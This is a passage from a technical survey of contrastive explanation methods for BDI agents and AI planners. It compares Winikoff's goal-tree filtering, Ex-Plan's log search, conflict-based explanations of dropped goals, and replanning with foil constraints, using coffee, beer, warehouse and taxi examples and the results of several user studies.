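| seq | Every branch, in a fixed order | Fetch the mop, mop the floor, rinse the mop |
| one | Any one branch whose condition holds | Mop or sweep |
| sone | The first branch, in a fixed order, whose condition holds | Use the robot's own mop, or failing that borrow one |
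| xone | The only branch whose condition can hold | Push a door that opens outwards, pull one that opens inwards |

The last three types are choice points, where the agent takes one of several branches. A plan in a BDI language translates easily into this form. The plan's trigger becomes a goal, its context condition is attached to a branch, and its body becomes the steps below that branch.

Winikoff's example is an agent that wants coffee and has three ways to get it:

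| Option | Condition | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| Kitchen coffee (poor but free) | A staff card is available | Get a staff card, go to the kitchen, get coffee |
| Office coffee (decent and free) | Ann, a colleague, is in her office | Go to the office, get a coffee pod, get coffee |
| Shop coffee (good but expensive) | The agent has money | Go to the shop, pay, get coffee |

Getting a staff card is a choice point too, because the agent can take its own card or borrow a colleague's.

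### Desires, beliefs and valuings

Even this small tree contains dozens of facts, and a programmer could call any of them a reason. Winikoff, Sidorenko and colleagues introduced the coffee example and the base method in *Why Bad Coffee?* (2021). They narrowed the options by asking what people cite when they explain their own actions, using categories from the psychologist Bertram Malle.

*F.EX A Coding Scheme for Folk Explanations of Behavior* (Malle, 2000) gives instructions for sorting everyday explanations into types. People explain intentional actions by citing desires, beliefs and valuings. Anne waters her plants because she wants them to thrive, which is a desire that can be fulfilled. She applies for a job because she thinks she fits the requirements, which is a belief that can be true or false. A valuing is a like or dislike, such as enjoying skiing, and can be neither fulfilled nor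 true.

In *Actor–Observer Asymmetries in Explanations of Behavior* (2007), Malle, Knobe and Nelson count something as a reason for an action only if the person had it in mind when forming the intention. Someone may fail to vote because she is lazy, but she doesn't think "I am lazy, so I shouldn't vote." Her laziness is part of what they call the causal history of her reasons.

A BDI agent meets this standard well for beliefs, since it actually checks a plan's condition before adopting the plan. Meeting it for valuings takes more work. Winikoff and colleagues use the term only for a preference for one available option over another. In their approach, the programmer labels each coffee with its quality, cost and distance, and states which of these matters most. The program can then explain that the agent chose the kitchen, despite its poorer coffee, because it was cheaper and closer.

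That "despite" is useful because Lipton had no rule for cases where several differences favor opposite outcomes. However, another of their sample answers recommends the shop for its quality and distance but leaves out that it is the most expensive option, even though the agent cares about price as much as quality.

### The full answer to "why X?"

The 2026 method first builds a full answer to the question "Why did you do X?", with no foil. It uses five rules:

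1. Include every goal above X in the tree, except choice points. Wanting kitchen coffee says more than wanting coffee, so the wider goal drops out.
2. Include the preconditions of X and of every action before it, unless an earlier step brought them about. Being at the shop is a precondition of getting shop coffee, but the trip to the shop takes care of it.
3. Include the conditions on X and on the goals above it. These had to hold for the agent to reach X at all.
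4. At each choice point above X, include the conditions that failed and so closed off other branches.
5. At each choice point above X, include a valuing for every branch that was open but that the agent did not take.

The last two rules apply in full only to choice points of type "one". A "sone" or "xone" choice point yields no valuing. At a "sone", the answer includes only the failed conditions of earlier branches, since the agent never reaches the later ones. At an "xone", it includes no failed conditions, because if one branch is open the others must be closed.

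Suppose the agent takes its own card, goes to the kitchen and gets coffee. A colleague's card was also available and the agent had money, but Ann was out. The full answer to "Why did you get your own card?" contains six reasons:

- The agent wanted kitchen coffee.
- It had its own card.
- A staff card was available.
- Ann was not in her office.
- It preferred its own card to a colleague's.
- It preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee.

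All six are true, but most would be irrelevant to someone who only wondered why the agent had not borrowed a card.

The 2021 version of the method could also include two kinds of reason that the 2026 version leaves out. The first is that an action prepared for a later one, as when the agent went to the kitchen in order to get coffee there. The second is that an earlier attempt failed. For example, an agent that sets off for Ann's office, finds that she has left for a meeting and goes to the shop instead can explain that it tried to get office coffee without success.

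### Removing what the foil shares

Winikoff answers the contrastive question "Why did you do X instead of F?" by taking the full set of reasons for X and keeping only those that also count against F. To find them, the program follows the tree upwards from X and from F until the two paths meet at their closest common ancestor. If that goal is a choice point, it is where the agent decided between X and F.

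| Kind of reason | What stays in the answer |
|---|---|
| Goals above X | Those that are not also above F |
| Preconditions | Those of X itself, but not those of earlier actions |
| Conditions on X and the goals above it | Those on X, and on goals that are not also above F |
| Closed branches and valuings | Those from the closest common ancestor and from choice points between it and X |

The rule about earlier actions is based on Grice's maxims of conversation, which Jasinski also used. Winikoff argues that someone who asks about X signals that X was the first thing they did not expect, so nothing before it needs explaining. But an owner who walks in halfway through the job may ask about the first thing they see.

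If the question is why the agent got its own card instead of borrowing a colleague's, the paths to the two actions meet at the goal of getting a staff card. The explanation drops the four reasons above that goal and keeps two, that the agent had its own card and that it preferred its own to a colleague's. Both pass the test in Miller's definition of a contrastive cause, because changing either would have led the agent to borrow a card. Changing any of the four dropped reasons would not have had that effect.

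The result is less tidy if the foil lies further away in the tree. Winikoff works out only the question about borrowing, but the same rules also apply to "Why did you get your own card instead of going to the shop?" These paths meet at the top, at the goal of getting coffee, so the filter removes hardly anything:

| Reason | Instead of borrowing a card | Instead of going to the shop |
|---|---|---|
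| Wanted kitchen coffee | Removed | Kept |
| Had its own card | Kept | Kept |
| A staff card was available | Removed | Kept |
| Ann was out | Removed | Kept |
| Preferred its own card to a colleague's | Kept | Kept |
| Preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee | Removed | Kept |

Three of the six reasons in the last column do not explain why the agent chose the card over the shop. If the agent had lacked its own card or preferred a colleague's, it would have borrowed one and gone to the kitchen anyway. If Ann had been in, the shop would have been no more attractive.

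If the foil were going to Ann's office instead of going to the shop, the filter would produce the same six reasons, because the paths meet in the same place. At a "one" choice point, the filter considers where the paths to the fact and the foil separate, but not which branch the foil is on. Lipton found the same fault in the exclusion model, which makes every foil interchangeable. A stricter filter would keep only what concerns the foil's own branch at the point of choice, and ignore the agent's later choices on its way to X. The answer about the office would then mention Ann, and the answer about the shop would mention the preference for kitchen coffee. Winikoff already has a partial rule of this kind for "sone" choice points, where the answer skips any branch that comes before the foil's.

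### When the question has no stated foil

If the owner asks only "Why did you do X?", the program has to guess the foil. Winikoff considers every valid foil, works out the contrastive answer for each, and combines them. With vf(X) for the set of valid foils and E(X/f) for the answer that contrasts X with f, the combined answer is

E(X/?) = ⋃ E(X/f), for all f in vf(X).

A reason therefore drops out only if it is irrelevant to every valid foil.

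Ideally, a valid foil F is an action that the agent could have done in place of X but did not. Checking this directly would mean exploring the possible runs of the program, so Winikoff uses a test on the tree instead. The closest common ancestor of X and F must be a choice point, and each action must be a possible first action of its branch. The foil's branch need not have been available, so going to Ann's office is a valid foil even when she is out, and the explanation then includes her absence.

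Getting one's own card has three valid foils in the coffee tree: borrowing a card, going to the office, and going to the shop. The last two bring in all six reasons, so the combined answer is again the full answer.

Going to the kitchen has no valid foil. It comes after the staff card step, so it cannot be the first action of its branch, and the combined answer to "Why did you go to the kitchen?" is empty. This follows from the assumption about the first unexpected action, because the agent had already committed to the kitchen by then. The question is still a natural one to ask. If the owner adds "instead of the shop", the program can apply the filter directly, and it returns four of the five reasons in the full answer. It leaves out only that the agent had its own card, which is a precondition of an earlier action.

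A robot could also learn what its user expects. Wang, Calandra and Klös (2025), in *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots*, describe a kitchen robot that keeps a list, for each action, of the actions that people expect to follow it. When its next action is not on the list, the robot explains itself and adds the action, so that it will not explain the same sequence twice. For example, when told to load cups into the dishwasher, it goes to the dishwasher first without the cups and explains that it cannot open the door with its hands full. The explanations come from the conditions of the plans active at the time. Wang and colleagues do not use the expected action as a foil, but the list would supply one, and it would be a better guess at the user's foil than using every valid foil in the tree.

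### How much shorter the answers get

A filter can only shorten an answer. To measure by how much, Winikoff generated 1,000 random trees with at least 20 nodes, at most five levels, and two to five branches for each goal. Nodes at levels two to four had a 50% chance of being an action, and all nodes at level five were actions. He based these settings on an existing 22-node tree for a pancake-making agent.

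For each action in a tree, the program generated a run in which the agent performs that action. It set the conditions on the path to the action to true. It set the conditions of rival branches to the values their type required, or to random values if the type was "one". It then counted the reasons in the full answer and in the contrastive answer for each valid foil.

Once full answers exceeded ten reasons, the median contrastive answer stayed at roughly the same length, while full answers grew to about 25 reasons. Much of the saving in length probably comes from leaving out the preconditions of earlier actions, which accumulate in a full answer as a run gets longer but never appear in a contrastive one.

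The full answers for the random trees are longer than they would be for most real programs. The published code gives each action its own precondition but no postcondition, so no action achieves a later action's precondition. In the coffee tree, however, getting coffee in the kitchen requires having a card and being in the kitchen, and earlier steps achieve both.

Winikoff also tried two trees from a competition for BDI agents, one for an elevator controller and one for a logistics program, and contrastive answers were again substantially shorter. The reduction in length is real, but the 1,000 trees are a poor guide to its size. They also don't show whether the filter keeps the right reasons. When Winikoff tested the answers on people, participants did not consistently prefer the shorter versions.

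### Finding the event that ruled out the foil

*Ex-Plan* needs no tree. It works from the agent's plans as written in AgentSpeak and from a log of what the agent believed, adopted, selected and did. For the household robot that orders beer online rather than get one from the fridge, Davies and Esfandiari reach the answer in four steps:

1. Find the real plan. The program follows the log's link from the action to its plan. If there is no link, it goes back to the last plan selected under the same intention. This is the plan for ordering beer.
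2. Find the foil plan. The program searches the library for plans that contain the foil. If there are several, it picks the one whose trigger and conditions most resemble those of the real plan, on the assumption that the owner has the closest alternative in mind. Only one plan gets a beer from the fridge.
3. Subtract. Writing Pre for a plan's trigger and conditions, the program computes Pre(foil plan) − Pre(real plan). This leaves whatever the foil required and the real plan did not.
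4. Search the log. For each condition left, the program looks for the last event before the agent selected the real plan that made the condition fail.

The two plans compare as follows:

| | Ordering plan | Fridge plan |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The goal that the owner has a beer | The goal that the owner has a beer |
| Conditions | The robot is at the fridge | The robot is at the fridge |
| | There is no beer in the fridge | There is beer in the fridge |
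| | | The robot is not holding a beer |

At the start of the log, the robot believes there is one beer in the fridge. The owner asks for it in cycle 3, and in cycle 4 the robot sets off. In cycle 8 it arrives, stops believing there is beer in the fridge, selects the ordering plan and places the order. *Ex-Plan* returns the part of this sequence that starts with the lost belief.

Davies and Esfandiari report that the subtraction leaves a single condition, that there is beer in the fridge. But their formula also leaves the condition that the robot is not already holding a beer, because only the fridge plan requires it. The extra condition doesn't affect the result here. The robot never held a beer, so the log contains no event that made the condition fail, and the last step returns nothing for it.

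But the same thing happens to a condition that was false from the beginning. Suppose the robot had started work in a house without beer and had never believed there was any. The empty fridge would still be the reason for the order, but the log would record no moment when the robot stopped believing there was beer, so the search as defined would find nothing. The program could avoid this by first checking which conditions held when the robot selected its plan, as Jasinski's status method does by replaying the log.

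### A crowded dining room and a left turn

Davies and Esfandiari tried *Ex-Plan* on two other small programs. In one, a cleaning robot skips the dining room and cleans the kitchen. The dining-room plan requires the room to be next and not crowded. The log shows that the robot learned of heavy foot traffic there and therefore dropped the belief that the dining room was next. *Ex-Plan* finds both events but treats them as separate obstacles, even though the first caused the second.

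The other program drives a car that usually turns right at a certain intersection but this time turns left. The right-turn plan requires the car's chosen route to go right, so *Ex-Plan* reports that the car dropped its belief that right was the chosen route. This nearly restates the question "Why did you turn left rather than right?" The actual reason is an earlier traffic report, which made the car reconsider and change its route. The plan for the intersection only carried out that decision.

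If the log records enough links, an optional step in *Ex-Plan* searches further back for the plan that produced the decisive event and for whatever triggered that plan. Another solution is to let the user keep asking questions. In *Explaining BDI agent behaviour through dialogue* (Dennis and Oren, 2022), the user and the agent may hold different views of which beliefs, plans and outside events led to an action, and they gradually reveal these views to each other. A passenger could then ask why the route no longer turned right and hear about the traffic. Davies and Esfandiari object that users may have to ask a long chain of questions before they reach the decisive one.

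The three scenarios show that *Ex-Plan* works on programs with a few plans each when the logs are detailed enough. Nobody has yet reported how well it works on a large program or how often it picks the wrong foil plan.

### Two answers to the beer question

Davies and Esfandiari also work out how Winikoff's method would answer the question about the beer. They start from four reasons: the robot wanted its owner to have a beer, was at the fridge, was not holding a beer, and believed there was no beer in the fridge. The filter then removes all but the last. On this account, both methods give the same cause, but *Ex-Plan* adds when and how the belief changed.

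This slightly overstates what the filter does. Winikoff's rules remove goals above both actions, along with the conditions on those goals, but they do not compare the conditions of neighboring branches. The ordering plan's own condition includes the robot being at the fridge, so that would stay in the answer even though the fridge plan requires it too.

The answer also depends on the type of choice point. The robot has five plans for getting its owner a beer, including two for when it is already holding a beer. If the programmer marks the choice among them as "one", the answer also includes the failed conditions of the four plans the robot did not use. Marking it as "xone" removes these conditions. *Ex-Plan*'s subtraction gives a cleaner contrast on this question because it compares the two plans condition by condition.

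The advantage disappears when the real plan and the foil plan are not local alternatives. The coffee agent's plan for getting its own card serves the goal of getting a staff card, while the plan for going to the shop serves the goal of getting coffee. If the owner asks why the agent got its card rather than went to the shop, *Ex-Plan* compares these two plans. What remains after subtraction is the goal of getting coffee and having money. The agent had both throughout, so nothing in the log made either of them fail. The decision took place one level up, between the kitchen plan and the shop plan, and *Ex-Plan* does not look there. Winikoff's method finds the right place by following the tree upwards, even if it then returns more than the owner needs. (When the foil belongs to a different top-level goal, there is no common ancestor to find.)

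| | Winikoff's method | *Ex-Plan* |
|---|---|---|
| What it needs | A goal-plan tree, the actions taken, and which conditions held | The plans as written and a detailed log |
| What it returns | Desires, beliefs and valuings | Events in the log |
| If nobody states a foil | It combines the answers for all valid foils | It cannot answer |
| If the choice lay higher up | It finds the choice point | It may compare the wrong plans |
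| If both options were open | It cites a valuing | It finds no event to cite |

### Beliefs that the log does not record

*Ex-Plan* can only find changes that have been set up to be logged. Many AgentSpeak programs contain rules by which the agent derives some beliefs from others. For example, a cleaning robot might have a rule that it is able to mop if its tank is full and its mop is intact. When the mop breaks, the log records the broken mop but may not record that "able to mop" became false. If the mopping plan has "able to mop" as its condition, the search fails. Davies and Esfandiari suggest logging derived changes too, or adding them to the log afterwards. Jasinski's method of tracing a derived belief back to its presumptions would also help, since it would lead to the broken mop.

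An explainer could also rerun the agent's reasoning, including its rules. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* proposes a "dry run" of this kind for questions about what an agent is not going to do. The explainer identifies the plan for the requested action, triggers the agent's reasoning and checks what prevents the agent from selecting that plan. Most agents would probably need modification to allow this.

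### When both plans would have worked

Sometimes nothing prevented the foil. A colleague's card was available, so the coffee agent could have borrowed it, and *Ex-Plan* would find no obstacle in the log. Davies and Esfandiari acknowledge that the answer then depends on how the interpreter chooses among applicable plans, and that the log would have to record why it chose one, such as a priority or the order of the plans.

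Winikoff's method gives the answer that the agent preferred its own card, but it derives this preference from the choice itself. The rule is that if another branch was open, the agent valued the one it took more highly. An agent that chose at random would give the same explanation, a problem that Jasinski's declared rankings also had. The value labels in *Why Bad Coffee?* can supply a real reason, such as cost or distance, but only if the agent used them when it chose.

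AgentSpeak doesn't specify which applicable plan an agent chooses. Jason, a common interpreter for it, takes the first one in the program by default, so a Jason agent may get its own card because the programmer happened to write that plan first. By Malle's standard, the order of the plans is part of the causal history and not a reason, because the agent did not consider it. The programmer can represent this correctly by marking the choice point as "sone". The explanation then leaves out the valuing and is only that the agent had its own card. If the programmer marks the same choice as "one", the agent behaves identically but claims a preference it never had.

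## What can a planner say about goals it dropped and actions it did not take?

A BDI agent's log contains no event that an explanation can cite when nothing ruled out the alternative. A planner can still give an explanation, because it builds each plan from a model of the world instead of picking one from a library. The model lists the facts that hold at the start and describes each action by its preconditions, the facts it makes true and the facts it makes false. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the starting facts to the goals.

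A program with such a model can also check whether any plan would have achieved a goal that the agent dropped, and it can build the plan the agent would have followed if it had swept instead of mopped. For a planner, this alternative plan is the history of the foil that Lipton's difference condition requires.

### Goals that do not fit together

A planner normally has to achieve every goal it is given. In oversubscription planning, it has too little time, fuel or money to do so and must drop some goals. In 2020, Rebecca Eifler and her co-authors worked out how to explain such cases through the conflicts among the goals. Eifler and Hoffmann built the method into a web tool in *Iterative Planning with Plan-Space Explanations* (2020). Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues extended it to more kinds of question in *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (2026).

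In these tools the user chooses the goals that the next plan must achieve. The planner returns a plan or reports that there is none, and the user asks questions and tries again. The answers come from two kinds of set:

- A minimal conflict is a set of goals that no plan can achieve together, although a plan exists for every smaller subset of it.
- A minimal correction is a set of goals whose removal makes all the others achievable, although removing only some of them would not be enough.

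Fouilhé and colleagues illustrate minimal conflicts and minimal corrections with a parent who wants to go shopping, cook dinner and take the children to a sports match. Cooking and the match both happen in the evening, so the parent can't do both. The only minimal conflict is therefore {cook, match}, and the minimal corrections are {cook} and {match}. Giving up both shopping and the match would also work, but it isn't minimal because giving up the match is enough.

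Every correction contains at least one goal from every conflict. If it missed one, the remaining goals would include that whole conflict, and no plan could achieve them all. Conversely, removing at least one goal from every conflict leaves a set that some plan can achieve, because any unachievable set contains a minimal conflict. The minimal corrections are therefore exactly the sets that include a goal from every conflict and contain no unnecessary goal. A program that has found all the conflicts can work out the corrections without any more planning.

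This is trivial with one conflict, but suppose that the shop is next to the sports ground, so that shopping also clashes with cooking but not with the match. There are now two conflicts, {cook, match} and {cook, shop}. Giving up the match alone is no longer enough, because shopping still clashes with cooking. The corrections are {cook} and {match, shop}.

### Why not cook, and how could I?

Suppose the current plan covers shopping and the match, and the parent asks about dinner. Here *g* is the goal the parent asks about, *T* is the set of goals the plan achieves, and *F* is the set of goals it does not. The program computes the answers as follows. In both cases, it discards any set that contains another set on the list.

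| Question | What the program computes |
|---|---|
| Why not *g*? | *C* − {*g*}, for every conflict *C* that lies within *T* ∪ {*g*} |
| How could I achieve *g*? | *R* − *F*, for every correction *R* that does not contain *g* |

In the original example, *T* is {shop, match} and *F* is {cook}. The conflict {cook, match} lies within *T* ∪ {cook}, and removing cook leaves {match}, so the answer to "Why not cook?" is that dinner conflicts with the match. For "How could I cook?", the only correction that doesn't include cook is {match}. The plan achieves that goal, so there is nothing to subtract, and the answer is to cancel the match.

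The two questions return the same set here, but their answers differ when the shop is next to the sports ground. "Why not cook?" then returns two sets, {match} and {shop}, because either one is enough to keep dinner out of the plan. "How could I cook?" returns one set, {match, shop}, because the parent would have to give up both. Jasinski's status method lacked this second kind of answer, from which the owner would have learned to remove all three obstacles to mopping.

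Sometimes the program finds no obstacle. If the plan covers only the match and the parent asks "Why not shop?", no conflict lies within {match, shop}, and the reply is that the parent can add shopping without giving anything up. This is useful to know, but it does not explain why the plan left shopping out. (The planner left it out because nobody had told it to include it.)

The answers also do not explain why the parent should go to the match rather than cook. The conflict is the same whichever goal the parent drops, so by Lipton's condition it explains why the plan does not include both goals, but not why it includes the match. That choice depends on the parent's preferences. Fouilhé and colleagues give the match a value of 3, cooking 2 and shopping 1, which makes the match and shopping the best feasible pair. Their explainer does not have these values, so it works out which goals the parent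 can achieve and leaves the choice open, whereas the argumentation method used a column of preferences to make the choice.

Another limit is that a conflict contains only goals. The pair {cook, match} does not show that both happen in the evening, because the timetable is part of the model, which the program treats as fixed. A user can partly get around this by stating a constraint as a goal. The planner accepts goals about the whole course of a plan, such as "never bring the kids shopping", written □¬at(kid, store), where □ means "always" and ¬ means "not". If a rule of this kind that the agent must follow is on the list of goals, the rule can appear in a conflict, and the agent can cite it.

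Goals about the course of a plan can also concern particular actions. Eifler and Hoffmann describe two trucks that deliver packages with limited fuel. One goal is for the red truck to avoid the road between the café and the packing station, and another is for packages 0 and 2 to travel in the same truck. These two goals form a minimal conflict. A user who asks why the red truck took that road learns that otherwise the two packages could not have shared a truck. The program can answer this question about an action by citing a goal because avoiding the action is on the same list of goals.

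### An afternoon with 224 conflicts

Fouilhé and colleagues tested these explanations on 131 people recruited online. Each person had 15 minutes to plan an afternoon for a family with two children, one driver and one car. The task had 19 goals, worth 1 to 3 points each, with 224 minimal conflicts and 313 minimal corrections. Reaching the best possible score of 27 points meant dropping six goals, including the parent's drink with friends, which was worth 3 points. Participants earned a bonus that grew with their score.

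One group chose questions from a fixed list and got answers from templates that listed every relevant conflict or correction. The other group typed questions in their own words or clicked on suggested ones. A language model, GPT-4.1-mini, translated each question into a formal query. The same algorithm as in the first group then computed the answer, and the language model put it into words. The language model did no planning and had no information about the goals' values.

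| | Template answers | Language-model answers |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 65 | 66 |
| Average score (out of 27) | 20.5 | 20.8 |
| Participants who reached 27 | 9 | 10 |
| Average number of questions | 22.8 | 11.4 |

The difference in scores was not statistically significant. The second group asked half as many questions, but a single question, such as "Can I enforce any other goals?", could trigger a query for every remaining goal. Their questions amounted to about 42 queries each. They also rated the explanations as significantly more helpful. Fluent wording made the tool more pleasant to use, but there is no good evidence that it led to better plans.

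Within the language-model group, people who asked more questions scored higher (correlation 0.33), while the template group showed no such link. Fouilhé and colleagues take this as a sign that the conversations helped those who used them most. Alternatively, keen participants may both ask more questions and score higher.

The researchers checked the translation of 100 questions by hand and found that the language model had correctly identified both the type of question and its subject in 91. Most of the errors were in routing. The model sometimes asked for unnecessary clarification, and sometimes treated a new question as a follow-up and answered it without running the algorithm. The second error is worse, because the user gets a fluent answer that is not based on a new computation. The study did not measure whether the wording of the answers matched the computed conflicts. With 224 conflicts,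 the language model has to select and summarise, so it can introduce errors even if the algorithm is exact.

Fouilhé and colleagues did not test planning without explanations in this study, because a 2022 study by Eifler and others had already found that people did better with conflict explanations than with none. Eifler and Hoffmann had earlier made the same comparison with six planning researchers from their own group who already knew the method, and called the outcome encouraging.

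### Making the planner use the foil

*Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (Krarup, Krivic and colleagues, 2021) describes a program that answers questions about a planner's actions. If a user asks "Why A rather than B?", the program turns B, the foil, into a constraint, adds it to the model and runs the planner again. It then shows the new plan beside the old one, marks the actions that differ and gives the cost of each plan. The user can also ask about the new plan, which adds another constraint.

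To find out which constraints they needed, the researchers showed 15 people three animated plans and collected 168 questions. They sorted 151 of these into seven types. The other 17 were not contrastive or had nothing to do with the plan.

| Question | Times asked | Constraint on the new plan |
|---|---|---|
| Why did the plan include A? | 75 | Leave out A |
| Why A at this point rather than B? | 35 | Do B at this point and replan the rest |
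| Why did the plan not include A? | 17 | Include A |
| Why A before B? | 10 | Do A after B |
| Why A outside this period? | 6 | Allow A only within the period |
| Why A at this time? | 6 | Do A at least so much earlier or later |
| Why not A within this period? | 2 | Include A within the period |

In the commonest type the user names no alternative at all, and the program takes the foil to be the same plan without A.

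The constraints work with ordinary planners because the program writes them into the model as goals. To make the planner include an action, the program gives the action an extra effect, a marker that records that the action has taken place, and adds this marker to the goals. To exclude an action, it adds a "not yet done" marker to both the initial state and the goals, and makes the action delete it. Every plan for the restricted model is also a plan for the original model once the program has changed the names back, and the program runs a separate check to confirm this.

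The running example is a warehouse with six shelves in a ring and two robots, Tom and Jerry. One pallet has to go from shelf 3 to shelf 6, and another from shelf 6 to shelf 1. A robot has to set up a shelf before either robot can unload there, and it cannot do so while holding a pallet. The two robots cannot be at the same shelf at once. In the original plan, which takes 20.003 minutes, Tom sets up shelves 6 and 1 and then moves aside, while Jerry delivers both pallets.

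Tom passes shelf 6 early on, so a user may ask why he does not pick up the pallet there. The program adds the constraint that Tom must load that pallet, and the new plan takes 23.502 minutes. Tom sets up both shelves, comes back for the pallet and delivers it to shelf 1. Jerry waits at shelf 5 with the other pallet because he cannot enter shelf 6 until Tom leaves.

That wait makes the foil slower and is the best answer to the user's question, but the program does not state it. The program marks the changed actions and gives the two durations, and the user has to trace the delay to the shelf that both robots need. Krarup and colleagues acknowledge that their interface leaves this step to the user.

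Twenty volunteers used the interface to explore the warehouse plan. Half saw two plans side by side with the differences and costs marked, and the other half saw the plans without these markings. Median satisfaction with the explanations, on a five-point scale, was 4 in the first group and 3 in the second. Both groups could ask contrastive questions and get new plans, so the study tested the markings and not the replanning. The reported p-value fits a test on about 160 separate answers rather than on 20 people, so the statistical evidence is weaker than it appears. Several participants still wanted reasons, and one expected a good explanation to show "the logic behind the reason" for an action.

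### When the planner had no good reason

Comparisons of plan quality are only as reliable as the planner. Finding the best plan is often too hard, so planners tend to settle for a good one. Krarup and colleagues generated hundreds of random questions about standard test problems and found that the constraint a question imposed sometimes led to a better plan than the original. In one problem about moving and stacking crates, replacing a single action cut the duration from 256 to 171. If a user had asked why the planner chose the original action, the correct answer would have been that it had not found the better plan.

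This also affects cases in which the foil is worse. The planner did not choose Jerry for the second pallet by comparing 20.003 with 23.502, because the second number was calculated only after someone asked. The comparison shows that the choice was good, but not what caused it, which may have been the order in which the planner searched. By the standard of a faithful explanation, a cost difference explains the planner's choice only if the planner weighed the two options.

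The planner can also satisfy a constraint without usefully answering the question. Suppose a user asks why Tom does not set up shelf 4. In the new plan, he goes to shelf 4 and sets it up, but nobody uses it and the rest of the plan stays the same. The plan takes 23.004 minutes, but the extra three minutes are spent only on this unnecessary task, so they don't show how shelf 4 might be useful.

Krarup and colleagues therefore tried a stricter constraint that required the action to contribute to a goal. The planner had Tom carry a pallet to shelf 4, unload it, load it again and drive on, which took 29.003 minutes. The trip to shelf 4 formally contributed to the goal, since Tom could not have unloaded the pallet there without it. To rule out such detours, the program would have to search for groups of actions that are unnecessary together, which the researchers leave to future work.

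### Foils that lead nowhere

A slight change in the wording of the user's question can change the answer greatly. The foil above, in which Tom loads the pallet at some point, adds three and a half minutes to the plan. Suppose the user instead asks why Tom sets up shelf 6 at the moment he arrives there rather than loading the pallet. The program keeps the original plan up to that moment, has Tom load the pallet, and runs the planner from there. No plan can then complete the job, because both robots are holding pallets, no shelf is ready, and neither robot can set one up.

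A person can see this dead end by looking at the warehouse, but the program reports only that it found no plan. This may mean that no plan exists or that the planner ran out of time. In the tests with random questions, the planner failed to find a plan within the time limit for 86 of 840 restricted problems. It failed most often, in 30 of 120 cases, when the constraint excluded an action, which is the constraint for the question people asked most.

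Telling whether no plan exists or the planner just failed to find one is even harder in hybrid systems, which combine discrete actions with continuous change, such as a car's speed falling as it brakes. No algorithm can decide in general whether a planning problem in such a system has a solution. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (Sarwar, 2025) adapts the method of adding the foil and replanning to these systems, and adds a way to prove that no plan exists. The proof examines which states the system could reach within a fixed bound, so it can show the user that no plan exists within that bound but can't rule out a plan beyond it.

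### When the user's model differs from the planner's

Even a proof does not tell the user why the foil is impossible. People usually suggest something because they believe it would work, so they are probably missing a fact the planner has. Sreedharan, Srivastava and colleagues (2019), in *Why Couldn't You do that?*, give the example of a woman who orders one taxi for herself and three friends. The booking system replies that this is impossible and offers two taxis. She does not know that a new city rule limits each taxi to two passengers.

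An earlier approach, model reconciliation, treats an explanation as a set of corrections to the user's model, chosen so that the planner's decision makes sense in the corrected version. In its original form, the program has to know what the user believes. Sreedharan and colleagues need less. They assume that the user's model is the planner's model with some kinds of fact missing, but not which ones. Their method has three steps:

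1. Start with simplified versions of the model in which the user's suggestion would work, and put facts back until it no longer does. These are the facts to tell the user.
2. Go back to a slightly simpler version in which the suggestion still works, and find its landmarks. A landmark is something that every successful plan must bring about at some point, such as having three passengers in the taxi.
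3. Return to the fuller version and find the first landmark, in order, that is now out of reach.

The method can use landmarks from the simplified model because removing facts from a model only removes obstacles. Every plan that works in the full model also works in the simplified one, so anything required by every plan in the simplified model is also required in the full model.

In the taxi example, the explanation consists of the city rule and the first subgoal that the rule makes unreachable, which is holding three passengers. Minimal conflicts include only the goals that clash, but this explanation also includes a fact about the world. It also lets an agent that must obey outside rules cite the rule that stopped it, even if that rule is in the model rather than the list of goals.

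Sreedharan and colleagues asked people recruited online to read a dialogue in which Alice suggests a different way to deliver a package and Bob has to explain why it would not work. In one test, 39 people chose among three explanations: the unreachable subgoal alone, the subgoal with one example of a failed plan, and a list of three failed plans. About 95% chose one of the two shorter explanations, which is a convincing result. In another test, about 75% of some 60 people preferred an explanation that included the subgoal to one that showed only a failed plan. This result is not convincing, because two of the three options included the subgoal and random choices would have given 67%. Neither test measured whether readers understood the obstacle.

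The assumption about missing facts also limits which misunderstandings the method can handle. It can handle a user who sees options that do not exist because they lack a fact. But if a user wrongly believes that a door is locked, and so sees too few options, simplifying the planner's model cannot reproduce that belief.

Krarup and colleagues make no assumption about what the user believes and let the user learn from the new plans. This is safer but slower, because a user who does not know that Tom cannot set up a shelf while holding a pallet may need to ask several questions to find out. Sarwar instead extends model reconciliation to hybrid systems. When no plan exists, his method looks for a smallest set of numerical constraints that cannot all hold. This set is much like a minimal conflict, except that its members are facts about the system's motion instead of goals.

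### What a cost difference leaves out

Even if the foil is possible, the planner is good and the user knows all the facts, a difference in time explains the planner's choice only if speed is what matters. In the original plan, Jerry does all the carrying. Having each robot deliver one pallet takes three and a half minutes longer, but a manager who wants to spread the wear on the robots could reasonably prefer it.

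The comparison cannot take this into account, because cost in the warehouse model is just duration. The manager cannot find out by asking more questions either, since each question restricts the plans without changing how cost is measured. A cost difference shows that the foil is worse by the agent's measure, but not why the agent uses that measure. Krarup and colleagues accept that users may have other preferences, and that some will end up rejecting every plan the planner offers.

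Sreedharan and colleagues suggest extending the program to treat a limit on plan cost as one more constraint, which would answer part of the objection. The program would then check whether Tom can deliver the pallet within 20.003 minutes and, if he cannot, look for the first subgoal that he cannot reach in time. The user would learn why the foil takes too long, but still not why the limit is on minutes.

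The same problem arises when a robot uses costs to choose a goal. *Ontological Foundations for Contrastive Explanatory Narration of Robot Plans* (Olivares-Alarcos, Foix and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot asked, "Can you bring me a drink?" It could bring tea from the microwave or cola from the fridge, so it makes a plan for each and compares them.

| | Tea | Cola |
|---|---|---|
| Number of tasks | 6 | 8 |
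| Cost | 27 | 59 |
| Expected duration (seconds) | 27 | 59 |

Their program collects the robot's information about both plans, removes what the plans share, and describes the rest in sentences at one of three levels of detail. It does some of the work that Krarup and colleagues leave to the user. The texts are shorter than those of an earlier program that described each plan in full. The robot can report that the tea plan is cheaper, faster and shorter than the cola plan, although "cheaper" and "faster" are the same fact here because cost and duration have the same values.

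By default, the robot counts a plan as better only if it is better in every respect. If one plan has a lower cost and the other is faster, the robot draws no conclusion. This cautious rule avoids weighing one quality against another. Olivares-Alarcos and colleagues leave any other criterion to their system's users, who might decide, for example, that cost matters more than the number of tasks.

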